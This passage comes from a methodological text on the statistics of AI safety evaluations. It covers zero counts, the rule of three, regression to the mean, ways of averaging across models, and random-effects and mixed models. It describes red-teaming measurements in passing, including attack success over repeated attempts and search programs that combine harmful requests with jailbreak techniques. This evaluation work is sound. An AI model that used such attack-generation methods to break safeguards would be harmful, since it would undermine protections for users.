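Here αᵢ sets the model's own baseline, and β is the logarithm of the risk ratio. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution with expected count μ, a zero count has probability e^(−μ), so it needs no correction. A model with zeros in both arms can also stay in the data, but if every model has its own αᵢ, it adds no information about β, because a very low baseline would explain its zeros whatever the risk ratio was.

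Holling and colleagues illustrate this with eight trials of self-help reading for young people with depression or anxiety. In two trials, nobody in either group dropped out. The conventional method excluded those trials and estimated that dropping out was 1.66 times as common with the reading (95% interval 0.93 to 2.95). A count model with a separate baseline for each trial put the ratio at 1.84 (1.22 to 2.77). The two excluded trials can't explain the difference, since they carry no information about the ratio in this count model either. The methods differed mainly in their estimates of how much the effect varied between trials, which the count model put at zero.

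### What zero events in n cases shows

If a model gives no unsafe answers in n independent cases, a team can be 95% confident that its true unsafe rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

If a model gives no unsafe answers in 500 cases, the 95% upper limit on its unsafe-answer rate is 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 cases with no unsafe answers, or more if many of the cases are variants of the same requests.

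The rule also gives an upper bound on how much an intervention could help. A model with no unsafe answers in 500 baseline cases probably has a true rate below 0.6%, so no intervention could lower it by more than 0.6 points on cases of that kind. The relative reduction could still be anything up to 100%.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Olmo's rate of zero on 200 English requests implies a limit of 1.5% for similar English requests, but its rate on the translated requests was nine times that limit.

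### A minimum for the denominator

Another way to avoid dividing by zero is to set a minimum for the denominator. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, did this in a study of whether defending a model against one risk, such as leaking private data, makes other risks worse. They compared 32 defended models with their undefended versions and calculated the relative change in each risk score as:

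(score with the defence − baseline) / max(baseline, 0.001)

Higher scores mean more risk, so a positive change means that risk rose. The minimum of 0.001 is lower than any nonzero baseline in the study, so it matters only when the baseline is exactly zero, where it determines the size of the result. For one Llama 2 model, a defence meant to protect privacy raised the share of biased questions the model answered from 0 to 0.103. This is an increase of 10,300% with a minimum of 0.001, but 1,030% with a minimum of 0.01.

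Meng and colleagues recognise that relative changes are unreliable at low baselines. They publish the raw scores and advise reading them alongside the relative changes. They also leave a comparison out of their summaries if the baseline is at most 0.05 and the score changes by less than 0.05. But a score that starts below 0.05 can't fall by 0.05, so the rule excludes every improvement from such a baseline while keeping increases in risk of 0.05 or more.

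Among the 14 defended models that other researchers had released publicly, the rule kept two comparisons with low baselines, both of them increases (from 0 to 0.103 and from 0.024 to 0.102). Of the 69 comparisons kept for these models, 41 were significant increases in risk and 8 were significant decreases. Leaving out those two would reduce the increases to 39, so they had little influence on the findings. With more models near zero, the same rule could make a set of defences look harmful even if increases and decreases were equally common.

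### More attempts move a model up the scale

A model's measured rate can rise from near zero without any change in its behaviour if the test allows more attempts. Suppose D's rates of 2% and 1% are the chances that a single attempt succeeds, that each rate is the same for every case, and that attempts are independent. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

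| Attempts per case | Baseline | With intervention | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 9 points | 48% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 23 points | 27% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7 points | 0.7% |

Model D's absolute reduction peaks at 25 points, with about 69 attempts. With 100 attempts, D's results are similar to model A's with one attempt, a reduction of 20 points, or 25%. With 500 attempts, D has reached the ceiling and the gain has almost disappeared.

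The number of attempts an attacker needs for a 50% chance of success doesn't depend on how many attempts the test allows. The attacker needs about 34 attempts without the intervention and about 69 with it. A useful summary for a very safe model is therefore that the intervention doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs.

The conversion fails if some cases are easier to break than others. Suppose D's baseline is 2% because half the cases have a 4% chance of being broken per attempt and the other half have no chance, and the intervention halves the 4% to 2%. The single-attempt rates are still 2% and 1%, but over 100 attempts they become 49% and 43%. That is a reduction of 6 points (12%), far less than the 23 points (27%) the simple formula gives.

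Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they sampled repeatedly. Making the sampling more random hardly changed the average chance of success per attempt, except at the highest temperatures. But it gave many prompts a small chance of success instead of almost none, so far more prompts succeeded at least once. A team that wants a success rate for 100 attempts should therefore measure it directly, or at least estimate the chance of success separately for each case.

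The number of attempts should match the situation the team cares about. An attacker with an automated tool might try 100 times, while a careless user might ask once. A rate over many attempts is also a poor measure of how effective an attack is. Neuwinger and colleagues found more failures when they tried several jailbreak templates on each request than when they tried one, but they attribute this to the extra attempts and not to more effective attacks.

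### Why gains follow baselines even when nothing works

The models with the highest baselines often appear to improve most. This can happen even if the intervention has no effect, because the reduction is calculated by subtracting the later score from the measured baseline. If random error raises a model's measured baseline by three points, it also raises the measured reduction by three points.

Suppose four models all have a true unsafe rate of 10%, both before and after the intervention. Each test result is three percentage points too high or too low, and each of the four combinations of before and after errors occurs in one model.

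| Model | Measured baseline | Measured with intervention | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 13% | 13% | 0 points |
| X | 13% | 7% | 6 points |
| Y | 7% | 13% | −6 points |
| Z | 7% | 7% | 0 points |

The mean reduction is zero, which is correct because the intervention did nothing. But the two models with high measured baselines appear to improve by three points on average, and the other two appear to get worse by three. The correlation between baseline and reduction is 0.71.

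Now suppose the team had measured all four baselines first and tested the intervention only on the two worst models, W and X. It would have reported a fall from 13% to 10%, a relative reduction of 23%. That fall would be *regression to the mean*. Models picked for extreme measurements tend to score closer to the average the next time, because bad luck contributed to the first score. The team can avoid the problem by using one baseline test to choose the models and a second, with fresh answers, for the comparison.

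The size of the problem depends on how noisy the test is compared with the real differences between models. If the intervention does nothing, each extra point of measured baseline brings an extra apparent reduction of

noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the true baselines)

points on average. In the five-model example, the baselines range from 1% to 80% and noise accounts for only about 0.2% of their variance, so this bias is negligible. In a study with 23 runs per model, a model with a true rate of 33% has a standard error of about 10 points. If the true rates also had a standard deviation of 10 points, an intervention that did nothing would seem to remove an extra half point for each extra point of baseline.

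Noise can make gains vary with the baseline, and so can a constant relative reduction, which takes more percentage points off the least safe models. Those larger gains don't mean that the intervention suits these models better. To find out whether it does, the team has to check whether the relative reduction or the odds ratio changes with the baseline.

### Control-risk regression

Medical researchers address this question with *control-risk regression*, in which the control group's risk stands in for how ill the patients were to begin with. Guolo (2021), in *Measurement errors in control risk regression*, writes the model as:

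ηᵢ = β₀ + β₁ξᵢ + εᵢ

For safety tests, ξᵢ would be model i's true baseline and ηᵢ its true rate with the intervention, both expressed as log odds or log rates. The last term, εᵢ, covers variation that the baseline doesn't explain. With log odds, a slope β₁ of 1 means the odds ratio is the same at every baseline. A slope below 1 means the intervention lowers the odds by a larger factor on models with higher baselines.

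The equation relates the baseline to the rate with the intervention rather than to the reduction, so the measured baseline appears on only one side. This removes the spurious correlation, but noise in the baseline still pulls the estimated slope towards zero. If the noise variance equals the variance of the true baselines, a true slope of 1 will appear as 0.5, and a team could wrongly conclude that the intervention works best on the least safe models.

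Guolo compares several corrections. *Likelihood methods* assume that the true baselines follow some distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimate it together with the slope. *Score methods* adjust the regression equations for the known amount of noise without assuming a distribution. *SIMEX* adds extra noise to the data, measures how the slope shrinks, and extrapolates back to zero noise.

In the example with a true slope of 1, the estimated slope is 0.50 with the original noise, 0.33 with twice the noise variance and 0.25 with three times. These slopes equal 1/(1 + m), where m is the multiple of the original noise variance, so setting m to zero recovers the true slope. A quadratic curve through the same three points would give 0.75 at m = 0, so the correction depends on the choice of curve.

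In Guolo's simulations, likelihood methods did better when effects varied greatly between studies, and score methods did better with little variation and few studies. SIMEX performed satisfactorily in every scenario.

Most of these methods start from measured log odds, which don't exist for a model with no unsafe answers. Tran and Guolo (2025), in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study-Level Covariates*, describe a version that can include zeros because it uses the counts, which it assumes follow a binomial distribution. They also add other characteristics of each study to the regression, which would let a safety team include factors such as a model's size. They warn that fitting the count-based version can fail, especially with few studies. Five models would be far too few for any of these methods to give a useful slope.

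Gentles, Stacey and colleagues (2013), in *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids*, analyzed 17 trials of materials that explain treatment options to patients. Without the materials, between 8% and 77% of patients, depending on the trial, correctly answered questions about the probabilities involved. The materials helped more where fewer patients already knew the answers. In a regression of the log odds ratio on the baseline log odds, the slope was −0.436 before correcting for noise in the baselines and −0.466 after, so the noise had not created the relationship.

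Such relationships seem to be uncommon in medicine. Gentles and colleagues cite Schmid and colleagues, who analyzed 115 meta-analyses and found a relationship between the baseline and the log odds ratio in only 14% after correction. Schmid and colleagues suggested that a relationship is more likely to be found when a meta-analysis has at least ten studies and their baselines vary widely. Many multi-model safety studies meet both conditions.

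*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) used a simpler check for ceiling effects. Gong and Wen studied programs that repeatedly edit a prompt to improve a language model's accuracy, and correlated the accuracy gain from each edit with the headroom before it. The correlation was only 0.047, and they concluded that ceilings were a minor factor. Noise in the starting accuracy would push this correlation up, because a score that is too low by chance increases both the headroom and the apparent gain, so the true relationship may be even weaker.

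A weak overall correlation doesn't rule out a ceiling on particular tasks. Mean starting accuracy on mathematics was 97%, so an edit could raise it by only about three points on average but could lower it by far more. Gong and Wen found that inserting reminders such as "make sure to" was associated with a 10-point loss on mathematics. Any edits that would have helped with harder problems could have raised these scores only slightly.

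### Harder tests, separate reporting and exclusions

If the test is too easy, the best remedy is a harder one. Wang, Yu and Zhang propose *Dynamic Boundary Evaluation*, which looks for cases that a model passes about half the time. It uses the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a model with ability a passes a case of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). The information one answer gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. A case that the model passes half the time therefore gives about 25 times as much information as one it fails 1% of the time.

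The method works in three steps:

1. Nine reference models answer each candidate case 40 times. The researchers keep the cases that at least one of these models passes between 20% and 80% of the time, and estimate their difficulty.
2. A new model answers cases from this set, which gives an estimate of its ability on the same scale.
3. If its ability lies outside the range that the set covers, a search program creates new cases. For tests of refusal, it combines plain harmful requests with jailbreak techniques and favours combinations that succeed about half the time. The reference models then answer the new cases so that the researchers can place them on the scale.

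This could show whether an intervention helps a model like D. But a case hard enough to break the safest model half the time may break all nine reference models every time, and then their answers can't show how difficult it is. The Rasch model also assumes that the same cases are hard for every model, but in the results from Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo failed more often on translated requests and Llama failed more often on the English originals.

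Regression to the mean also affects the choice of cases. If most cases have almost no chance of producing an unsafe answer, many of those that produce one about half the time in a few attempts did so by chance. Their unsafe rate would fall on a second test even without an intervention, so the team needs to collect new baseline answers to the cases it selects. The resulting rates describe performance on deliberately difficult cases and are weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

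If harder tests also find almost no unsafe behaviour, the team can report the safest models separately. In the five-model example, the mean reduction for A, B and C is 15.3 points, or 45% in relative terms. D and E together gave 15 unsafe answers in 1,000 cases before the intervention and 15 after it. With independent arms, the 95% interval for their combined risk ratio is 0.49 to 2.03, so it is unclear whether the intervention halves unsafe behaviour in very safe models, doubles it or has no effect. Combining D and E is more informative than reporting +50% for one and −100% for the other.

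The team could also exclude models near the floor or ceiling, but it should choose the rule before seeing the results and use only each model's baseline to apply it. A rule that required at least ten unsafe answers with the intervention would drop D because its count fell to five, and keep E because its count rose to ten. The mean relative reduction would then fall from 17% to 9%.

Deciding which models to exclude after seeing the results can cause a larger bias in the other direction. Suppose a team tests a useless intervention on many models that each have a true unsafe-answer rate of 1% and gave five unsafe answers in 500 at baseline. If the team then discards every model whose count rose, because such small counts are unreliable, the remaining models will show an average relative reduction of about 28%, even though their counts are just as unreliable.

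A separate baseline test is useful here too, because otherwise the same random error can affect both whether a model is included and how much it seems to improve. Even a fair exclusion rule limits what a study can conclude. For example, a study that drops every model with a baseline below 5% can't show whether the intervention makes the safest models worse, which a developer planning to use it on such a model would need to know.

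## Combining the models into one summary

The right way to average the changes measured in each model depends on what readers want to know. A developer who wants to use a prompt on an untested model needs a different number than a regulator does if the regulator wants to know how much harm the prompt would prevent across all the models in use.

### Matching the weights to the question

An average gives each model a weight, and the weights determine which models drive the result.

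| Question | Weights | Answer in the five-model example |
|---|---|---|
| What does the intervention do for a typical model in this set? | Equal weights, or all the weight on the middle model | 32% reduction (geometric mean) or 50% (median) |
| What would it do for a new model? | Weights from a random-effects model, plus a prediction interval | Anything from a 77% reduction to a 62% increase |
| How much harm would it prevent in total? | Each model's share of use | 35% if people use all five equally |
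| How bad is the worst model? | All the weight on one model | The highest unsafe rate falls from 80% to 60% |

To estimate total harm, the team multiplies each model's unsafe rate by its share of use and adds up the results, once without the intervention and once with it. With equal use, the total falls from 26.6% to 17.4%. But if 96% of requests went to model E and 1% to each of the others, the total would rise by about a fifth, from 2.28% to 2.77%. The shares should count only the kind of request in the test, because a model that handles most ordinary traffic may receive few attacks.

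The "worst model" can mean the one with the highest unsafe rate (A) or the one that the intervention harms most (E). In either case, the team should retest that model with fresh answers because of regression to the mean. If 22 models each had a true unsafe rate of 33%, the intervention had no effect, and the team ran 23 cases per arm on each model, the largest apparent increase in the unsafe rate would average about 26 percentage points.

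### Comparing the averages

Computer engineers often summarise a machine's speed on many programs in one score, and they have argued for decades about which average to use. In 1986, Fleming and Wallace warned in *How not to lie with statistics* that the arithmetic mean of ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean of risk ratios can make an intervention appear harmful whether a team adds it or removes it. For example, the intervention halves model D's unsafe rate and doubles model E's, so the risk ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests that the intervention raises the unsafe rate by 25% on average. The ratios for removing the intervention are 2 and 0.5, so their arithmetic mean is also 1.25. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

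The mean risk ratio across all five models is 0.83, a 17% reduction. Inverting each ratio before averaging gives a mean of 1.67, which corresponds to a 40% reduction. A mean of relative reductions therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of which arm to divide by, and it is hard to think of a case where it is the best summary.

Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, gives a more general rule. The researcher first decides which quantity matters, then whether equal absolute changes or equal relative changes in it should count equally. The arithmetic mean is correct for absolute changes and the geometric mean for relative changes. If equal absolute changes should count equally but the researcher has measured something inversely proportional to the quantity that matters, the harmonic mean of the measurements is correct.

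The harmonic mean could apply to safety if a team cared about how many attempts an attacker needs. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the expected number is one divided by the unsafe rate. The average over the five models rises from 32.8 attempts to 36.3, a gain of only 11%, because D and E account for 150 of the 164 attempts in the baseline total and their changes cancel out.

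The geometric mean also has a drawback, because a doubling in one model cancels a halving in another. E's five extra unsafe answers therefore cancel the 100 that the intervention removed from B. That is reasonable for describing how the intervention affects a typical model, but not for estimating total harm.

The ratio of the average rates gives a 35% reduction. This equals the mean of the models' relative reductions weighted by their baselines, so A gets 60% of the weight, B 30% and E less than 1%. The method suits a question about total harm under equal use, but the result mainly describes A and B, the two least safe models.

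Extreme values have little effect on a median, but a team has to specify which median it took. The median of the five relative reductions is 50%, while the median unsafe rate falls from 10% to 4%, a reduction of 60%.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for a compromise between the mean and the median. They studied programs that learn to play Atari games by trial and error, where a huge score on one game can dominate the mean. The median has the opposite problem, since scores of zero on almost half the games would not change it. The median is also imprecise, and they found that on a benchmark of 26 games, researchers would need roughly 50 to 100 training runs to estimate it reliably, while most studies used three to five.

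"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the results and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. In the five-model example, dropping the highest and lowest relative reductions leaves 25%, 50% and 50%, which average 42%.

The interquartile mean drops extreme results, which can hide the most important result for safety. It leaves out model E no matter how much worse E gets. A team that uses this mean should separately report any model whose unsafe rate rose.

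Two other summaries from Agarwal and colleagues adapt well to safety. Their *optimality gap* measures how far scores fall short of a target and ignores any surplus. If a team considered a 5% unsafe rate tolerable, it could average each model's excess over 5%, counting models at or below 5% as zero. In the example, this average falls from 23 points to 14. Their *performance profile* plots the share of results above each possible threshold. In the example, the share of models with unsafe rates above 5% falls from three in five to two in five, while the share above 50% stays at one in five.

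The share of models that improved, here four out of five, is the easiest summary to understand. But it ignores the size of each change, and a useless intervention would appear to improve about half of the models by chance. Even five improvements out of five would have a p-value of 0.06.

Agarwal and colleagues compared methods on 55 Atari games and found that the ranking depended on whether they used the median, the interquartile mean or the optimality gap. They say this happens because each summary captures only one aspect of performance, and they recommend publishing the full performance profile.

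### Why precision weights depend on the scale

Medical researchers usually give more weight to more precise results. The standard method, which Deeks and colleagues describe, weights each study by one divided by the variance of its estimate, which makes the combined estimate as precise as possible. When models have very different baselines, though, the weights depend heavily on how the team expresses the change.

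| Model | Weight, absolute reduction | Weight, log risk ratio | Weight, log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1% | 82.9% | 41.4% |
| B | 3.1% | 13.8% | 41.4% |
| C | 9.7% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| D | 42.1% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| E | 42.1% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| **Combined result** | **1.8 points** | **30% reduction** | **odds ratio 0.40** |

A rate near zero varies by only a fraction of a point between tests, so models D and E dominate the combined estimate on the absolute scale. That estimate is a reduction of 1.8 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.8), although the unweighted mean is 9.2 points. On the log risk-ratio scale, precision depends mainly on the number of unsafe answers. Model A gave 700 across both arms and D gave 15, so A dominates the estimate on this scale. The combined reduction is 30% (24% to 35%), close to A's own 25%.

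Each model had 500 cases in each arm, so the weights differ only because the models' unsafe rates differ. They don't reflect how many people use a model or how much its failures matter. The formula would even give all the weight to a model with no unsafe answers in either arm, because the estimated variance of its absolute reduction is zero.

Precision weights make most sense when every result estimates the same underlying effect. Deeks and colleagues warn that if the effects differ, the combined figure may describe an effect that does not exist in any population, and that its confidence interval will be too narrow. Of the five models, only D had a reduction between 0.8 and 2.8 points.

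### How pooling can reverse a result

Some teams skip the weights and add up all the unsafe answers in each arm. This can make a successful intervention look harmful if the two arms contain different mixes of models.

| | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Less safe model | 80 of 100 (80%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| Safer model | 90 of 900 (10%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Both models pooled | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 544 of 1,000 (54%) |

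Both models improve, but the pooled rate more than triples because most of the cases with the intervention come from the less safe model. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

The *Mantel-Haenszel method* avoids this problem by comparing the arms within each model before combining the models. For each model, the team multiplies the number of unsafe answers in one arm by the number of cases in the other arm and divides by the model's total cases. The team then adds the results for each arm across models. The sum is 540 × 100/1,000 + 4 × 900/1,000 = 57.6 with the intervention and 80 × 900/1,000 + 90 × 100/1,000 = 81 without it. The risk ratio is 57.6/81 = 0.71, a reduction of 29%.

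Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, found a reversal of this kind in a meta-analysis of heart attacks among patients taking the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. When they pooled the counts in 157 other meta-analyses, the effect changed direction in nine, though never significantly. Reversals seem to be uncommon in medicine, where trials usually have arms of similar size.

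AI studies can easily end up with unbalanced arms, for example if a team reuses baseline runs from a different mix of models or loses more runs in one arm to technical failures. Comparisons between attacks have the same weakness. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) analyses attacks on models with several levels of defence, and its raw success rates partly reflect which model and level each kind of attack faced. The study therefore estimates what the rates would be if attackers used each kind of attack on a random combination of model and level.

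If every model has as many cases in one arm as in the other, pooling can't reverse the result in this way, but models with more cases still get more weight. *WeClawArena* (2026), a security benchmark for agents that work with several users, pools cases to calculate a success rate for each type of attack. It then gives those rates equal weight when averaging them to score a model's resistance, so a type of attack with many cases doesn't count for more.

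Even with balanced arms, a total can hide harm to a subgroup. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be fairer in one respect makes it less fair in others. The overall results showed no such side effect, but when the study separated ambiguous questions from clear ones, it found significantly worse bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability on the ambiguous ones.

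### Random-effects models

A *random-effects model* drops the assumption that the intervention works equally well everywhere. Each AI model has its own true effect, and these effects vary around an average. The analysis estimates the average and the amount of variation. With log risk ratios, the simplest version has five steps:

1. Calculate each model's log risk ratio yᵢ and its variance vᵢ. For A, these are −0.288 and 0.0018.
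2. Calculate the precision-weighted average, with weights wᵢ = 1/vᵢ. This is −0.355, which is the 30% reduction from the table.
3. Measure how far the results spread around it with Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − average)². If all five models had the same true effect, Q would be about 4, the number of models minus one. It is 21.7.
4. Convert the excess into a between-model variance, τ² = (Q − 4)/(Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ). This gives 0.092, so the true log risk ratios have an estimated standard deviation of 0.30.
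5. Average again with weights 1/(vᵢ + τ²).

The new weights are 33% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 8% each for D and E. They are more equal than before because the same τ² is added to every model's variance. The average log risk ratio is −0.49, a 39% reduction in risk. On the absolute scale, the same procedure moves the average from 1.8 points to 8.5. This is close to the plain mean of 9.2 because the differences between models are much larger than the sampling noise.

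The analysis also gives a new estimate for each AI model by combining that model's own result with the average. The weight on the model's own result is τ²/(τ² + vᵢ), so noisier results move further towards the average. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* or *partial pooling*.

| Model | Measured risk ratio | Weight on its own result | Risk ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 98% | 0.75 |
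| B | 0.50 | 89% | 0.51 |
| C | 0.40 | 58% | 0.48 |
| D | 0.50 | 24% | 0.58 |
| E | 2.00 | 24% | 0.81 |

Shrinkage changes the estimate for E from a doubling of unsafe answers to a 19% reduction. This is sensible if E resembles the other models, since five extra unsafe answers are weak evidence of harm. But if the intervention harms very safe models, shrinkage would hide that harm. A team should publish the measured results next to the shrunken ones.

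Partial pooling can also make a comparison more precise. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulated two language models that differed in accuracy on three sets of questions, one of them small. Resampling the answers gave an interval from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero, so it failed to detect the difference. The study recommends a *hierarchical model*, which estimates the separate results and their spread together and so reduces the noise from the small set. Its advantage depends on its prior assumptions being reasonable.

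### Predicting the effect in a new model

A confidence interval for the average effect becomes narrow if a team tests enough models, even when the effects vary widely. A *prediction interval* covers the range where the true effect in a new model probably lies. Deeks and colleagues give a simple 95% version:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, and t comes from the t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of models minus one. For five models, t is 2.78. The average log risk ratio is −0.49 with a standard error of 0.18, so the interval runs from −1.46 to 0.48. As a risk ratio, that is 0.23 to 1.62, or from a 77% reduction to a 62% increase.

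Five models provide very little information about τ². The method above gives 0.09, but two alternatives that often perform better, restricted maximum likelihood and the Paule-Mandel method, give 0.11 and 0.20. With 0.20, the prediction interval widens to 0.15 to 2.5. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* discusses an older formula for the interval that uses one fewer degree of freedom. With the original estimate of 0.09, that formula gives 0.20 to 1.87.

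Even the average effect is uncertain. The basic 95% interval for the average risk ratio is 0.43 to 0.87, which excludes 1, the value for no effect. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which allows for uncertainty in τ², gives 0.34 to 1.10, which includes 1. Deeks and colleagues generally prefer this method when there are more than two studies and the estimated τ² is above zero, so the team can't be confident that the intervention works on average across models like these.

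Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals with about five or more studies, but warn that with few studies the intervals can be much too wide or too narrow. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) found that with more than three studies, their intervals usually contained the new effect about 95% of the time. Methods that ignored the uncertainty in τ² usually did so less than 95% of the time.

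Noma and Schwarzer (2026) account for this uncertainty by simulation in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*. They repeatedly draw a plausible τ², then a plausible average given that τ², then a new effect given both. In their tests, the intervals did at least as well as existing ones and were generally only slightly wider.

A coverage rate of 95% is an average over many analyses, so some intervals may cover almost the whole range of true effects while others cover far too little. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* therefore advises caution even when a method's average coverage is right.

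All these intervals are for the new model's true effect. A test of that model would add sampling noise, so the measured risk ratio could easily fall outside the interval, especially if the model's baseline was low. On the absolute scale, the prediction interval runs from an increase of 11 percentage points to a reduction of 28, which is useless for a model that starts at 1%. If the new model's baseline is known and the effect seems to vary with baseline, the control-risk regression in the previous section can give a better prediction.

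### Mixed logistic models

The random-effects analysis above first reduces each model's results to a log risk ratio, which causes trouble when counts are zero. A *mixed logistic model* uses the individual answers instead:

log odds of an unsafe answer from model i = αᵢ + (β + bᵢ) × (1 with the intervention, 0 without)

Here αᵢ sets model i's baseline, β is the average log odds ratio, and bᵢ is the amount by which the effect on model i differs from that average. The bᵢ, which statisticians call *random slopes*, usually follow a bell curve with variance τ², as before. The baselines can be separate unknowns or follow a bell curve of their own, in which case they are called *random intercepts*.

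Because odds ratios are non-collapsible, β does not directly give the change in the average unsafe rate. The team can get that change by using the fitted model to predict each AI model's rate with and without the intervention, then averaging the differences. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did something similar in a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. It fitted a hierarchical model to five tasks, predicted each participant's result on each task, and reported risk ratios.

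Many studies include random intercepts but no random slopes. This allows baselines to differ but assumes that the odds ratio is the same for every AI model. If the odds ratio varies, the confidence interval for β is usually too narrow for a claim about AI models in general.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a mixed model of this kind in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* to study *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They gave an attacking model 45 versions of its instructions and used each version to generate 100 attacks on each of five target models. After technical failures, 20,812 attacks remained. Their mixed model had random intercepts for the target, the type of risk and the template behind the instructions.

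The variance between target models was 0.074 in log odds, a standard deviation of 0.27. A difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 1.31. For the type of risk named in the instructions, the multiplier was 1.24. Feffer and colleagues concluded that instructions account for nearly as much variation in attack success as the choice of target.

That conclusion depends on which targets the researchers chose. All five had public weights, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. When the researchers added one proprietary frontier model, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035. One standard deviation now multiplies the odds by 5.7, far more than the type of risk does. For one model to have this effect, attacks on it must have succeeded well under 1% of the time, compared with about 17% for the other five. Five similar models and one extreme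 one don't fit a bell curve well, so the new variance is a poor basis for predicting how a seventh model would behave.

Adding the sixth model barely changed the estimated effects of the instructions, and all four instruction properties remained statistically significant. This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that resists almost every attack adds little information about which instructions work best, so the five original models still determine the result. In a separate analysis of the frontier model, three of the four properties were significant, but instruction length, by far the strongest predictor overall, was not (p = 0.33). So few attacks on this model succeeded that the result does not show that length has no effect.

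The results for individual models also suggest that a single odds ratio is too simple. For attacks meant to undermine a user's autonomy, naming a very specific harm instead of a broad one lowered the success rate on an older Mistral model from 23.8% to 9.7%. On GLM-5.2, the rate rose from 11.5% to 12.9%. The odds ratios are 0.34 and 1.14, and a statistical model without random slopes would combine them into one figure.

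Large datasets allow more detailed statistical models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, nine benchmarks and 13 *scaffolds* (the software that lets an AI model act as an agent). The statistical model includes separate terms for how well an AI model suits a benchmark and how well it works with a scaffold on that benchmark. A safety team with five AI models and one intervention has too little data for this, and may not even be able to estimate the variance of the random slopes.

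### Related models

Random-effects and mixed models usually treat AI models as independent, but many share training data, methods or even weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the same architecture and found that they came from only six independent training runs. Models from different companies can also be related. The same study confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

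As with related test cases, each additional model from the same family adds less new evidence. If effects within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the five targets in the red-teaming study, three from one family and two from another, would provide about as much evidence as 2.8 independent models. With a correlation of 1, they would provide as much as 1.9.

One remedy is to resample whole families when calculating a confidence interval. *Spanner* (2026), which uses models' weights to measure how closely they are related, did this with 34 lineages. Comparisons between pairs of models create a similar problem, because each model appears in many pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples models instead of pairs.

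Allowing for dependence between results can greatly change a confidence interval. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 groups of models and found that making a risky request more specific raised harmful compliance by 10.7 points. One of their tables gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 23.8 points for this estimate, while another gives 8.7 to 12.8. The narrower interval probably treats all 2,335 pairs of answers as independent, and the wider one probably allows for some of the dependence between them.

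Another remedy is to split each model's effect into a part shared with its family and a part of its own. Linguists do this because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) studied whether languages that use suffixes also tend to put words like "in" after the noun. A statistical model with a component for each language family fitted the data far better than one that treated languages as independent.

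Splitting τ² into variation between families and variation within them would also improve predictions for AI models. If half of τ² came from differences between families, the prediction interval for a new model would be about 30% narrower if it belonged to a thoroughly tested family than if it came from a new one. But to estimate the split, a team needs several families, with several models in some of them. Two families are far too few for this or for resampling.

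### Hand-picked models

A random-effects model treats the tested AI models as a random sample from a larger population. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* gives *exchangeability* as the condition for predicting the effect in a new case. This roughly means that nothing known in advance would lead us to expect a larger effect in the new case than in the tested ones. A team can rarely claim this for AI models, because it usually tests models that are popular, cheap or easy to access, and a model released next year may differ from all of them.

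Permission can also determine which models a team tests. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their proprietary models, received no reply and left those models out. The one proprietary model they could test changed the variance between targets 41-fold, so the missing models could also affect the summary.

Alternatively, a team can limit its claim to the models in its study. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) takes this approach to test cases, since researchers often construct an evaluation set in advance and treat it as the whole population of interest. The team can treat its set of models the same way.

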